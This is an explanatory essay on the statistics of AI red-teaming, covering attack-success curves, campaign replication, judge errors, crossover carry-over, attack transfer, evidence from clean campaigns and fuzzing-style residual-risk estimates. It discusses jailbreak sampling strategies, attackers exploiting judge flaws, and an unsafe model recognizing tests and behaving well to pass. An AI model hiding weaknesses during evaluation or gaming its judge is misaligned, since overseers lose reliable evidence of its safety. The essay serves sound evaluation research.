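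Anthropic describes the curve as the probability that an attacker finds a successful attack within 1, 10 or 15 attempts, but doesn't say exactly how the 15 are chosen. By the September card, the benchmark had grown to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and Claude Fable 5.1 faced them in 7,124 runs, about four per attack. The 15 attempts therefore almost certainly combine different attacks on a scenario, since four runs of one attack are too few to measure success within 15.

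The published single-attempt rates also differ from successes divided by runs. For Claude Fable 5, attacks succeeded on 1.43% of the runs it answered itself and 1.13% of those a fallback model answered, yet the published rate is 0.6%. One possible reason is that Gray Swan calculates a rate for each scenario and then averages those rates with equal weight.

Whatever the exact rule, people wrote these attacks before the test began, so the fifteenth attack is the same whether the first fourteen succeeded or failed. The curve therefore can't show an attacker learning during the test.

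### Why some curves flatten and others steepen

On this benchmark, 3.1% of single attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, and attackers broke 20.0% of scenarios within 15 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 3.1% chance of success, the 15-attempt figure would be $1-0.969^{15}$, or about 38%. As with the earlier figures for Claude Opus 4.5, the actual figure is probably lower because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, so many of the successes fall on scenarios that another attempt has already broken.

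The way Gray Swan draws the attacks is unlikely to explain the gap. Each scenario had about 40 attacks. Suppose exactly one of them always works and the rest never do. Fifteen different attacks would include it 37.5% of the time, compared with 31.6% for 15 random draws that allowed repeats. Avoiding repeats therefore makes the curve steeper, so the differences between scenarios would have to be even larger to bring the result down to 20%.

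Those differences could take more than one form and still fit both published figures. Attacks could have a 14% chance of success in 22% of scenarios and no chance in the rest, or their successes could follow a beta-binomial model with a correlation of about 0.18. After 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success has levelled off at 22% in the first model, while in the second it has reached about 37% and is still rising.

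Fable 5.1's success rates were 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0% for 1, 10 and 15 attempts. They rise almost in proportion to the number of attempts, but this doesn't prove that the scenarios are alike. All three figures are based on five successful runs out of 7,124, and most of the successful attacks were in computer-use scenarios. When success is this rare, repeated successes in one scenario are also rare, so the rate would rise this way even if the scenarios differed.

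Learning within a case has the opposite effect. Suppose an attacker starts with a 3% chance of success and gains one percentage point after each failure. The attacker would succeed within 15 attempts 80% of the time, compared with 37% if the chance stayed at 3%.

Both effects can be present in one curve. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports a test in which an attacker refined its attacks on coding scenarios over 200 attempts. With the model's reasoning on, the success rate was 0.3% for one attempt and 10.0% for 200. Independent attempts at a constant 0.3% would have reached about 45%. The attacker could learn, but the curve was much flatter than the formula predicts, presumably because most scenarios offered few openings however long it tried. So an attacker may be learning even if the curve is flat. A tester can separate the two effects by running a learning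 attacker and an independent one on the same cases with the same number of attempts, as OpenAI did in the experiment described earlier.

### Running the campaign again

To find out how much a learning attacker's success rate varies, testers need to replicate the campaign. Kaur's definition of replication requires a different operator or random seed, and no shared state. Changing only the seed shows how much results vary for the same attacker, who may make a discovery in one campaign and miss it in another. A new operator may also have different skills, so changing operators shows how much results vary among attackers.

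Suppose a tester runs $M$ campaigns of $L$ cases each, with fresh cases every time. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance of the underlying success rate between campaigns, and $\sigma_w^2$ the average variance of a single result within a campaign. The variance of the overall success rate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar p)=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{M}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{ML}=\frac{p(1-p)}{ML}\bigl[1+(L-1)\rho\bigr].$$

Adding cases to each campaign reduces only the second term. In the 100-case example, $\sigma_b^2$ is 0.1517 and $\sigma_w^2$ is 0.0603, so ten campaigns of 100 cases give a standard error of 12.3 points. If every campaign uses the same $L$ cases, differences between those cases add another term that more campaigns won't reduce. The campaigns measure how much the attacker's success rate varies on those cases, but not how the rate would change on a new set.

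A tester can use this method without knowing $\rho$, by calculating one success rate per campaign and dividing the standard deviation of those rates by $\sqrt{M}$. But the result can still mislead when there are only a few campaigns. In the example, there is a 34% chance that three campaigns, the number OpenAI ran with GPT-Red, would all miss the weakness. Their success rates would then all be close to 5%, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the attacker is consistently weak. With ten campaigns, the chance that all of them miss it falls to 2.8%.

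Dividing the same 1,000 cases into 100 campaigns of ten would give a more precise estimate, but for an attacker that stops after ten cases. By the formula, the standard error would fall from 12.3 points to 4.0, assuming the attacker still has a 30% chance of finding the weakness in each campaign. But a shorter campaign gives it less time to look. If the discovery is equally likely at every case, an attacker with a 30% chance of making it in 100 cases has only a 3.5% chance in ten, and its mean success rate would be 8% at most.

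A better way to save money is to keep the learning phase at full length and shorten the measurement. The tester trains ten attackers from separate starts, freezes each one and tests it on fresh cases. In the example, the standard error is 12.3 points with 100 fresh cases per attacker and 12.4 points with 20.

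## When attack success rates can be compared

In a NeurIPS 2025 position paper, Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions people draw from them. The rates being compared measure different things or measure them badly, so running more tests wouldn't help.

### The argument step by step

Someone who says an attack with a 65% success rate is better than one with a 40% rate is generalizing to untested cases. The claim is therefore about each attack's underlying probability of success, which the measured rate estimates.

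That probability depends on what counts as a success, which goals the tester samples from, what the attacker knows and may do, and how the tester combines several attempts into one result per case. If any of these changes, the rate estimates a different quantity.

Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that a comparison of attack success rates is meaningful if it meets two conditions. Conceptual coherence means that it makes sense to compare the probabilities the two rates are meant to estimate. For example, if more patients survived two years on a new drug than survived three years on the old one, that would not be a reason to prefer the new drug. Measurement validity means that each rate estimates its probability accurately.

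Running the same procedure on both systems doesn't guarantee either condition. If a developer has trained the newer system on the benchmark, the benchmark no longer measures the same thing for both. The procedures also don't always have to match. For example, a test for toxic speech in Canada needs one definition of toxicity but different methods for English and French.

### One response against 392

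The paper's main example of an incoherent comparison comes from Huang and colleagues, who reported that their attack succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for an older attack called GCG. The new attack sampled 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 sampling settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one. GCG refined its attack over 500 steps but received only one response. The 89% is therefore roughly the chance of at least one success in 392 responses, while the 31% is the chance of success in one. A fairer test would have sampled 392 responses for GCG too, using attacks from its intermediate steps.

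Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the sampling experiment with 49 responses per request under each setting. The chance that a single response succeeded stayed at about 20% under almost every setting, but the chance of at least one success in 49 rose as sampling became more random. More random sampling made success less likely on many requests, but it slightly raised the near-zero chance on others, which can be enough to make at least one success likely over 49 attempts.

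Chouldechova's team also re-examined a study by Chu and colleagues, which gave 17 attacks about 50 attempts per request but sent the plain requests only once. The team sent the same 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with very random sampling, and recorded at least one success for 83% of them. The best of the 17 attacks had reached 88%, and most had stayed below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but much of the best attack's apparent advantage may have come from its extra attempts.

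### Invalid cases and unequal judges

Those 160 requests also illustrate a failure of validity. Chu and colleagues wrote them to violate AI providers' usage policies, yet models complied with 31% to 52% of them without any attack. Chouldechova's team compared the ten requests about political activities with OpenAI's policy and found that complying would clearly violate it in one case, might violate it in seven and would not violate it in two. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

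The judge can also distort a comparison. Let $\alpha$ be the true probability of success on one attempt. The judge's true-positive rate, TPR, is the share of real successes it recognizes, and its false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. The expected reported rate is

$$R=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

In the paper's example, attacks actually succeed half the time against each of two models. The judge labels about 80% of each model's responses correctly, but the mix of errors differs. For model A, it counts 76% of real successes and 16% of failures as successes, so the reported success rate is 46%. For model B, it counts 90% of real successes and 30% of failures as successes, so the reported rate is 60%, and the 14-point difference is entirely due to the judge's errors.

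Changing the judge can reverse which of two models appears more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when a rule-based judge scored the responses. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

### When the attacker meets one model first

One condition for comparing attack success rates is that the attacker starts each campaign with the same memory. Suppose models A and B are equally robust. An attacker without notes succeeds on 20% of cases against either model, and an attacker with notes from a campaign against the other model succeeds on 32%. If a tester attacks A first and then B without deleting the notes, the rates will be 20% for A and 32% for B, and B will look much weaker only because the attacker had more experience.

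The simplest fix is to run a separate campaign against each model and delete the attacker's notes before each one. Another is to attack A first in half of the campaigns and B first in the other half. The average success rate against each model is then 26%, so the models look equal again, although 26% is neither a new attacker's rate nor an experienced one's.

| Design | Rate on A | Rate on B | Apparent gap |
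|---|---|---|---|
| A always first, notes kept | 20% | 32% | 12 points |
| Separate campaigns | 20% | 20% | None |
| Crossed order, lessons worth 12 points both ways | 26% | 26% | None |
| Crossed order, lessons from A worth 12 points and from B worth 4 | 22% | 26% | 4 points |

Medical researchers call the crossed design a crossover trial, and they call the lingering effect of the earlier treatment carry-over. As the last row shows, crossing the order removes carry-over only if it is equally strong in both directions. Let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be the newcomer's success rates, and let $g_{A\to B}$ be the number of points that lessons from A add to the rate on B. The expected gap in a crossed design is

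$$\mu_B-\mu_A+\tfrac12\,(g_{A\to B}-g_{B\to A}).$$

Sparrow, DeMolles and colleagues (2023), in *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson's disease*, found the same bias in simulations. They simulated a treatment with a true effect of 2.0 and a carry-over of 1.0, and a control with no carry-over. The standard analysis estimated the effect as 1.5 on average, too low by half the carry-over.

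Doctors try to prevent carry-over by leaving a gap, called a washout, between treatments. Li, Yu and colleagues (2015), in *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis*, warn that crossover trials are unsuitable when the first treatment changes the patient permanently, as a vaccine does. An automated attacker's notes don't fade either, but a tester can delete them. Separate campaigns are therefore usually better for automated attackers. It is best to run several per model, because one campaign may give only as much information as very few independent tests.

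Crossing the order is more useful with human red-teamers, who can't forget what they have learned. It also lets the tester compare each person's results on both models, so differences in skill matter less. The tester could instead use only the first model each person attacked, but should decide this in advance. Li and colleagues note that checking for carry-over and then discarding the second period's results if there is any gives biased estimates.

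With more than two models, a tester can choose attack orders in which each model immediately follows every other model equally often. *Multivariate Analysis of Data From Crossover Clinical Trials* calls such a design balanced for first-order carry-over, which is carry-over from the immediately preceding treatment. This balance may not be enough for an attacker with a library of strategies, because it can also use lessons from models it attacked much earlier.

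An attack can also affect later runs by changing an application's stored data, as Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *GreyZone*, a benchmark for comparing red-teaming services. In their simulated online shop, they restore a saved copy of the store's data between runs.

A tester who wants an experienced attacker can let it learn on a third model, save a copy of its memory and start the campaigns against both A and B from that copy. Both rates then describe an attacker that started with the same experience, although what it learned may still work better against one model if that model resembles the third.

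### Attacks developed on one model and replayed on another

Replaying old attacks takes less work than running a new campaign, but the results depend on both how robust the models are and how well the attacks transfer. Suppose a tester could succeed on 40% of cases against either of two models, A and B, by developing attacks for that model. If the attacks developed on A succeed on only 15% of cases when replayed on B, B will look much more robust than A. If the tester had developed the attacks on B, A might have looked more robust.

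Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine models with fixed weights, then tried the attacks found against each model on the other eight. The attacks didn't always transfer well, which they take as evidence that the attacker had learned to look for weaknesses specific to each model. In the resulting nine-by-nine grid, the models compared along the diagonal each faced attacks developed for them, while only one model in each row did and the other eight faced replays of the same attacks.

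OpenAI also replayed attacks from GPT-Red's main training run on GPT versions outside that run. The attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on newer ones. This is good evidence that the newer models resist these attacks better, but it doesn't show that an attacker starting from scratch would succeed twice as often on the older ones. If many of the attacks were tailored to newer models, they may have worked less well on older ones, and the difference for an attacker starting from scratch could be larger.

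For another comparison, OpenAI ran GPT-Red against each model from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6, letting it develop new attacks for each. The results therefore don't depend on whether attacks transfer between models, although GPT-5.6 had already trained on GPT-Red's attacks. Success rates also can't be compared directly if the attacker's version differs, as when last year's attacker is run on an old model and this year's on a new one. In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues found that later versions of an attacker did better against nearly every version of the defender.

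Attacks can also transfer better in one direction than the other. *ContextualJailbreak (2026)* found that attacks developed on harder targets tended to work on easier ones, but those developed on weaker targets rarely worked on the strongest. The selection rule that Zymet and colleagues trained, however, transferred in both directions between Llama-3-70B and Mistral-7B.

An attacker's strategies may transfer to a new model even when its existing test cases don't. In *TreeTeaming (2026)*, a study of models that process images and text, test cases developed against DeepSeek-VL succeeded 18.80% of the time when replayed on GPT-4o. When the attacker kept the strategies but wrote new test cases for GPT-4o, it succeeded 81.60% of the time. Some of that gain probably came from refining the new cases against GPT-4o. Still, a tester can't assume from failed replays that the strategies will do as badly.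 *SIR* likewise found that a principle learned only from failed attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 raised the success rate on a model from another family.

### Judge errors that the attacker learns

Judges often disagree about the same attacks and responses. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) ran 25 categories of attack from Garak, an open-source testing tool, on three models. They compared Garak's evaluators, which mostly follow fixed rules, with a language-model judge. The two disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 categories, and on more than half of responses in six of them. In those 22 categories, a separate verification model agreed with Garak's evaluators on 72% of responses and with the language-model judge on 89%. The verification model agreed with a human on 93% of a sample of 200.

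False successes accumulate over repeated attempts, just as real ones do. *A Coin Flip for Safety (2026)* examined this using 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful and people then labelled. In one comparison, an attack that made up to 10,000 attempts per request had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for false successes. The correction can't account for real successes that the judge missed, because people labelled only the flagged responses.

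Unlike that attack, which sampled its attempts independently, a learning attacker can save a false success in its notes and repeat it. Suppose attacks on two models each truly succeed on 5% of 100 cases. In the campaign against one model, the attacker discovers on case 20 that the judge accepts a certain kind of harmless response as a success. It elicits that response in the remaining 80 cases, and the judge accepts it 60% of the time. This adds about 48 false successes and raises the reported rate to around 50%. In the campaign against the other model, the attacker never finds the flaw, so the reported rate stays at 5%.

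The false successes all depend on one discovery, so testing more cases won't average them out. The problem is likely to be worse for robust models. Suppose a judge recognizes every real success and wrongly accepts 5% of failures. If attacks truly succeed 30% of the time, about 90% of the recorded successes are real. If they succeed 1% of the time, only 17% are real. An attacker that learns from recorded successes will then learn mostly from the judge's mistakes.

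Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, studied how this kind of learning begins. They trained a small model on mathematics problems, with a language-model judge's verdict as its only reward. For each type of bad answer, they multiplied how often the model gave it before training by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where the model learned to exploit the judge, it exploited the type with the highest product first. Choosing the type with the highest acceptance rate would have predicted this correctly in only six of those runs. The model exploited the judge only on hard problems, where correct answers were rare.

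Lyu and colleagues had added examples of the bad answers to the model's earlier training, and runs without those examples showed no exploitation. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often red-team attackers will exploit judges. But if the same pattern holds for those attackers, a judge could inflate the success rate on one model and not on another, because the models differ in how often they produce responses that the judge scores wrongly.

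Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI's own attackers commonly exploit ambiguous cases, in which the grading code counts a response as a violation although the written rule is unclear. One attacker specialized in such cases during training. Grading errors also matter when almost no attacks succeed. When OpenAI reran human-written attacks from the public competition on GPT-5.6, the only recorded success was a grading error.

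Training an attacker with several different judges may make it less likely to exploit a judge's errors. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model (2026)* found no significant exploitation when varied language-model judges supplied the reward, but more in early experiments that used a single automated detector. A tester can also use one judge for the attacker's feedback and another for the final score. This only partly solves the problem, because different judges make some of the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a judge's accuracy fell as low as 17% on responses that all the other judges had misjudged.

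For some attacks, the tester can check the outcome directly. One of Zhou and colleagues' tests searches outgoing email for real customer data, whatever the attacker or target reports. Where this isn't possible, people can label a sample of responses from each model and use the judge's error rates to correct the reported rate:

$$\alpha=\frac{R-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

In the earlier example with reported rates of 46% and 60%, this gives the correct rate of 50% for both models. The sample must come from the campaign itself and include responses the judge marked as failures. Error rates from an older set of responses won't reflect a flaw that the attacker has since learned to exploit.

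### When the ranking survives

Someone choosing between models may not care whether the rates are exactly right, as long as the safer model still comes out ahead. This is a reasonable defence if the errors affect both models equally. When the judge has the same TPR and FPR for both, the expected gap between the reported rates is

$$R_B-R_A=(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})(\alpha_B-\alpha_A).$$

If a judge has the same error rates on two models and accepts real successes more often than failures, it ranks the models correctly but shrinks the gap between them. For example, a judge that accepts 80% of real successes and 10% of failures turns true rates of 10% and 20% into measured rates of 17% and 24%. If the judge's error rates differ between the models, the ranking can be wrong unless the true gap is large enough to outweigh that difference.

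Erez and colleagues provide some support for this defence. The uncertainty their judges introduced depended mainly on the type of attack and was similar across the three models, so comparing models on the same mix of attacks should cancel some of the error. But they measured how often judges disagreed, not whether the errors raised or lowered each model's attack success rate. An attacker that learns could also find a flaw in the judge while attacking one model and miss it while attacking the other.

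The same reasoning applies to the order of testing. In the example with models A and B, lessons from A added 12 points to the attack success rate on B. If a newcomer's true rates had been 40% on A and 20% on B, the measured rate on B would have been 32%, and B would still have looked more robust. If the true rate on B had been less than 12 points below the rate on A, A would have looked more robust instead.

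Some comparisons have no single correct ranking. Suppose every attempt against one model has an independent 2% chance of success, while attacks on another always work on 5% of cases and never on the rest. With one attempt per case, the first model is safer, because attackers succeed on 2% of cases rather than 5%. With 100 attempts per case, attackers succeed on 87% of cases against the first model and still 5% against the second, so the second is safer.

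## What a campaign that finds little or nothing shows

When a campaign produces no successful attacks, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the success rate. Someone deciding whether to release the target also wants to know how much this result should change their view of its safety, which depends on how often the same campaign would find nothing in an unsafe model.

### The weight of a clean result

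Kaur compares two hypotheses: that the target's risk is elevated, and that it is acceptable. Let $q_1$ be the chance that a campaign finds harm in a model with elevated risk, and $q_0$ the chance that it finds harm in an acceptable one. An unsafe model then passes with probability $1-q_1$, and an acceptable model with probability $1-q_0$. If $n$ independent campaigns are all clean, the likelihood ratio is

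$$\Lambda=\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^{n}.$$

The odds that the target is unsafe after the test equal the odds before it times this ratio, so a smaller ratio is stronger evidence of safety. Kaur measures the evidence in bits, where each bit halves the odds. For a learning attacker, $n$ is the number of whole campaigns run from scratch, because the attempts within a campaign depend on each other.

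Suppose a campaign finds harm in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. Finding no harm is then one ninth as likely if the target is unsafe as if it is acceptable (0.1/0.9), which is 3.17 bits of evidence that the target is acceptable. Someone who initially gave the target a 50% chance of being unsafe should lower that to 10%.

If a different attacker also finds harm in 90% of unsafe models, but in 85% of acceptable ones, each clean campaign multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 0.1/0.15, or two thirds. Five clean campaigns then give 2.92 bits of evidence, which is less than one gives when the attacker rarely finds harm in acceptable models. If $q_0$ were also 90%, a clean result would give no evidence.

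| Test | $q_1$ | $q_0$ | Clean results | Evidence | Chance that the target is unsafe, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of prompts | 0.1% | 0.05% | 520 prompts | 0.38 bits | 44% |
| Campaign that separates safe from unsafe | 90% | 10% | 1 campaign | 3.17 bits | 10% |
| Campaign that separates safe from unsafe | 90% | 10% | 5 campaigns | 15.85 bits | 0.002% |
| Campaign that finds harm in most models | 90% | 85% | 5 campaigns | 2.92 bits | 12% |

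Kaur chose these rates to illustrate the formula, not to describe real attackers. They show why a high attack success rate against unsafe models isn't enough to make a test informative. They also show how much a good attacker can reduce the testing needed. With the rates in the first row, a tester would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match the evidence from one clean campaign with the rates in the second.

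How much evidence is enough depends on how much worse it would be to release an unsafe model than to delay an acceptable one. Suppose it would be 100 times as bad, and the odds that the model is unsafe are even before testing. Kaur's rule would then allow release only once those odds had fallen to 1 to 100. That takes three clean campaigns if $q_0$ is 10%, or twelve if it is 85%. With fixed prompts, if an unsafe model fails on 1% of them and an acceptable one on half as many, it takes 915 prompts without a failure. If the unsafe model fails on only 0.01%, and the acceptable one again on half as many, it takes 92,097.

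### When the campaign finds one failure

A single failure can count for or against the target, depending on how many failures an unsafe model would have produced. Suppose an unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.5%. In 520 prompts, we would expect about five failures from the unsafe model and between two and three from the acceptable one. Kaur calculates that finding just one failure gives 2.77 bits of evidence that the target is acceptable. Finding none would give 3.78 bits.

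With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, even the unsafe model would probably produce at most one failure. A single failure is then 0.63 bits of evidence for elevated risk, while a clean result is 0.38 bits of evidence in the target's favour.

Kaur concludes that a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure when the unsafe model's failure rate is above about 0.13%, and weaker evidence below that. This is correct when evidence is measured in bits, but it doesn't mean that a clean result could outweigh a failure found elsewhere, because above about 0.27% a single failure and a clean result both favour the target. Whatever the rates, a failure that testers can reproduce proves that the target has a weakness, which the developer can try to fix.

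### Measuring the two chances

Testers can't estimate $q_1$ from the target, because they don't yet know whether it is unsafe. They need a positive control, a reference model known to have the weakness. They can run the same campaign against it several times, with the same budget and judge, to measure how often the attacker finds the weakness. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none report how often their testing finds harm in them.

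Without this number, readers can't tell whether an attacker that found nothing was strong or weak. If the weaker of Gray Swan's two coding attackers had found nothing, that would have been poor evidence about what the stronger one could do.

A few runs against the control leave $q_1$ very uncertain. If the attacker finds the weakness in nine out of ten campaigns, the 95% Wilson interval for $q_1$ is 60% to 98%. If $q_0$ is 10%, one clean campaign against the target could then provide anywhere from 1.2 to 5.7 bits of evidence.

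The control must also resemble the kind of unsafe model the testers are worried about. If a developer makes the control by removing all of a model's safety training, almost any attacker will find harm in it. The real target may have a single obscure flaw, which the same attacker would usually miss. The measured $q_1$ would then be too high, and the clean result would look like stronger evidence than it is.

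Estimating $q_0$ is harder, because it requires a model known to be acceptable. Testers could only establish that with more testing, which would have its own $q_0$ to estimate. But an upper limit on $q_0$ gives a lower limit on the evidence from a clean campaign. With $q_1$ at 90%, a clean campaign provides 3.32 bits of evidence if $q_0$ is zero, 3.17 bits if it is 10% and 2.32 bits if it is 50%. A tester who knows only that $q_0$ is below 50%, and uses that limit, therefore underestimates the evidence by at most one bit.

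A clean result can be strong evidence that a model is acceptable even when $q_0$ is high. Suppose each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success against an unsafe model and a 1% chance against an acceptable one. A campaign of 100 attempts then finds harm in 99.4% of unsafe models and 63% of acceptable ones. An acceptable model is about 62 times as likely to pass as an unsafe one, so a clean result provides about 6 bits of evidence. The high $q_0$ mainly means that acceptable models will often fail the test.

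### A target that recognizes the test

If an unsafe target behaves better when it recognizes a test, a control using a reference model that doesn't will overestimate $q_1$. Kaur raises this problem but doesn't measure its size, which could be large. Suppose the control gives a $q_1$ of 90%, but there is a 50% chance that an unsafe target would recognize every campaign as a test and behave well throughout. The unsafe target then passes one campaign with probability $0.5+0.5\times0.1$, or 55%. If $q_0$ is 10%, a clean result gives 0.71 bits of evidence that the target is safe, instead of 3.17.

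Running more campaigns wouldn't solve this. The unsafe target has at least a 50% chance of passing every campaign, no matter how many are run, so the clean results together provide at most one bit of evidence that a target is safe. Even if the attacker carries no memory from one campaign to the next, the results all depend on whether the target recognizes tests. A better control would be a model known both to have the weakness and to hide it during tests.

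### Estimating what remains unfound

The likelihood ratio helps a tester judge whether the target is unsafe. A tester who has already found some weaknesses may instead want to know how likely the next attempt is to reveal a new one. Software developers face the same problem with fuzzing, which tests a program by running it on many generated inputs and watching for crashes. A fuzzer can run for a week without causing a crash, and its user must decide when to stop. The residual risk is the chance that the next input reveals an undiscovered bug.

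*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) uses methods from ecology to estimate how much a fuzzing campaign has missed. Ecologists who sample insects in a rainforest use the rare species in the sample to estimate how much they have missed. In fuzzing, a "species" is a kind of program behaviour, such as one path through the code.

The simplest method dates from the Second World War, when Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good were working on German naval codes. They wanted to know how likely the next message was to use a key that they hadn't seen before. The Good-Turing estimate of this chance is

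$$\hat U=\frac{f_1}{n},$$

where $f_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and $n$ is the number of tests, or in this case messages. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* includes a simulation with 2,000 messages. They used 1,009 different keys, 802 of which appeared once, so the estimate is 802/2,000, or 40.1%. Of the next 1,000 messages, 41.2% used a key that hadn't appeared in the first 2,000.

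To see why this works, set aside one of the $n$ tests at random. Its kind will be missing from the other tests only if that kind appeared exactly once, which has a chance of $f_1/n$. If all the tests came from the same unchanging process, the one set aside is just like a new test. If kind $i$ has probability $p_i$ on every test, then

$$E\!\left[\frac{f_1}{n}\right]=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}.$$

Each term is the chance that a new test reveals kind $i$ after $n-1$ earlier tests have missed it.

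Suppose 500 independent red-team attempts produce 60 successes of nine kinds, three of which appear only once. The estimated chance that the next attempt produces a tenth kind is 3/500, or 0.6%. The success rate is 12% because most successes repeat a kind already seen.

A campaign that finds no failures has no kinds of failure to count, so fuzzing researchers also count kinds of harmless behaviour. The first crash would be new behaviour, so the chance of seeing new behaviour is at least as high as the chance of a first crash. Böhme ran a popular fuzzer, AFL, on the image library libjpeg-turbo. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 7 in a million, or one new path every minute and a half at the fuzzer's speed. After 24 hours, only 95 paths had appeared exactly once, and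 the estimate had fallen to about 8 in 10 million. AFL had still found no crash after a week.

After 12 hours, the rule of three would have given a much tighter bound on the chance of a crash, about 5 in 100 million, if the inputs had been independent. But the count of paths also shows whether the program is still doing things nobody has tested, which a count of zero crashes can't show.

### Fuzzers that learn

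AFL's inputs weren't independent, because AFL learns from earlier ones. It is a greybox fuzzer, which starts with sample inputs, called seeds, and makes random changes to them. When a changed input reaches new code, the fuzzer adds it to the seeds and changes it further. A blackbox fuzzer never updates its seeds in this way.

Liyanage (2021) explains in *Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing* that each new seed changes the chances of later discoveries, so the chance of finding a particular bug rises during the campaign. Researchers call the resulting error in their estimates adaptive bias. The reasoning behind the Good-Turing estimator no longer applies, because a test held out from early in the campaign isn't like a new one.

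Suppose a red-team attacker makes 1,000 attempts, and five kinds of failure appear once each. It finds the fifth on the 1,000th attempt, and what it learns gives every later attempt a 5% chance of revealing another new kind. The Good-Turing estimate of that chance is 0.5%, a tenth of the true value.

*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzers systematically underestimate residual risk in greybox fuzzing, and by a large amount. An engineer who stops when the estimated risk looks acceptable might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach that level. Liyanage also reports substantial underestimates in experiments with the greybox fuzzer LibFuzzer.

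The underestimates can be worst just before a breakthrough. Ten minutes into one of Böhme's campaigns, the inputs had run 70.5% of the statements in libjpeg-turbo. A standard extrapolation predicted 71.7% after 15 minutes, but it reached 83.3%. Successes in the prompt-injection competition jumped similarly when reusable templates appeared.

Böhme argues that adaptive bias fades in a long fuzzing campaign because new seeds become rarer, so the fuzzer changes less over time until it behaves like a blackbox fuzzer. This is less reassuring for red-teaming, where a campaign may run out of budget while the attacker is still improving.

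### Correcting for learning

Liyanage, Lee and colleagues (2024) tried to predict how quickly a learning fuzzer would find new code later in its campaign, in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*. Their method takes many short stretches of the record so far, during which the fuzzer changes little. It shuffles the results within each stretch to imitate a fuzzer that doesn't learn, then estimates the rate of discovery. The estimates fall roughly on a straight line when rate and time are both plotted on logarithmic scales, and the method extends that line to predict later rates.

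The team ran 30 week-long campaigns on each of five programs and compared their predictions with those of an older method from ecology that ignores learning. The older method predicted too little new code for four of the programs. The team's method had errors at least ten times smaller for four of the five, especially once a campaign had run for more than 50 hours.

Liyanage and colleagues also used both methods to predict when discovery would slow to a chosen rate, as an engineer might do to decide when to stop. The new method did significantly better on three programs. But at the times it predicted, the typical campaign on these programs was still finding new code 53% to 85% faster than the chosen rate, compared with 88% to 149% faster at the times the older method predicted. An engineer relying on the new method would therefore still have tended to stop too early.

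### When one test finds many things

Another error makes the estimate too high. One input can reach hundreds of new pieces of code, because the code behind a branch often runs together. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary program whose 100th input is the first to enter a large, rarely used section. The number of pieces of code seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by the 100 inputs gives an estimate of 10.21, which can't be a probability.

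Their solution is to count the inputs that reached at least one piece of code no other input reached, instead of counting the pieces of code themselves. In the example, there are only three such inputs, so the estimate is 3/100, or 3%.

Lee and Böhme tested this on eight programs, running a fuzzer with its learning switched off 20 times on each. They checked each estimate by running an equal number of further inputs and counting how many reached new code. Good-Turing estimates were too high in most cases, and the new estimator's median error was about a fifth of Good-Turing's. On the database program SQLite, a tester who wanted to stop when the chance of new code fell to one in a thousand should have stopped after about 6 minutes. Using Good-Turing, the tester would have stopped after 356 minutes, and using the new estimator, after 7.

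Both methods greatly overestimated the chance of finding an actual bug, since most new code is harmless. In tests on four programs with bugs, the average error was between 124 and 3,557 times the true risk for Good-Turing and between 39 and 348 times for the new estimator, depending on the program.

### Whether the two errors cancel

The two errors usually push the estimate in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to be the same size. Learning makes the estimate too low because most of the data come from before the fuzzer improved. Dependence between the things found in one test makes it too high because a single discovery counts many times.

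Lee and Böhme also tested estimators with learning switched back on. One counted only discoveries made since the fuzzer last added a seed, and its estimates were too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program. Another combined separate estimates for each seed, and its estimates were too high by a factor of about 70 on average. Counting inputs instead of pieces of code reduced that factor to about 33. Some of the remaining error came from newly added seeds, which the formula gives a high default value until the fuzzer has tried them.

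Correcting only one of the errors can make an estimate worse. Suppose that in 1,000 red-team attempts, ten kinds of failure appear once each, all in a single attempt that gave the attacker control of an administrator's account. Good-Turing puts the chance of finding a new kind of failure on the next attempt at 10/1,000, or 1%. Counting that single attempt instead of its ten failures lowers the estimate to 0.1%. If the attacker has learned enough from that attempt to raise the actual chance to 5%, the corrected estimate is further from the truth.

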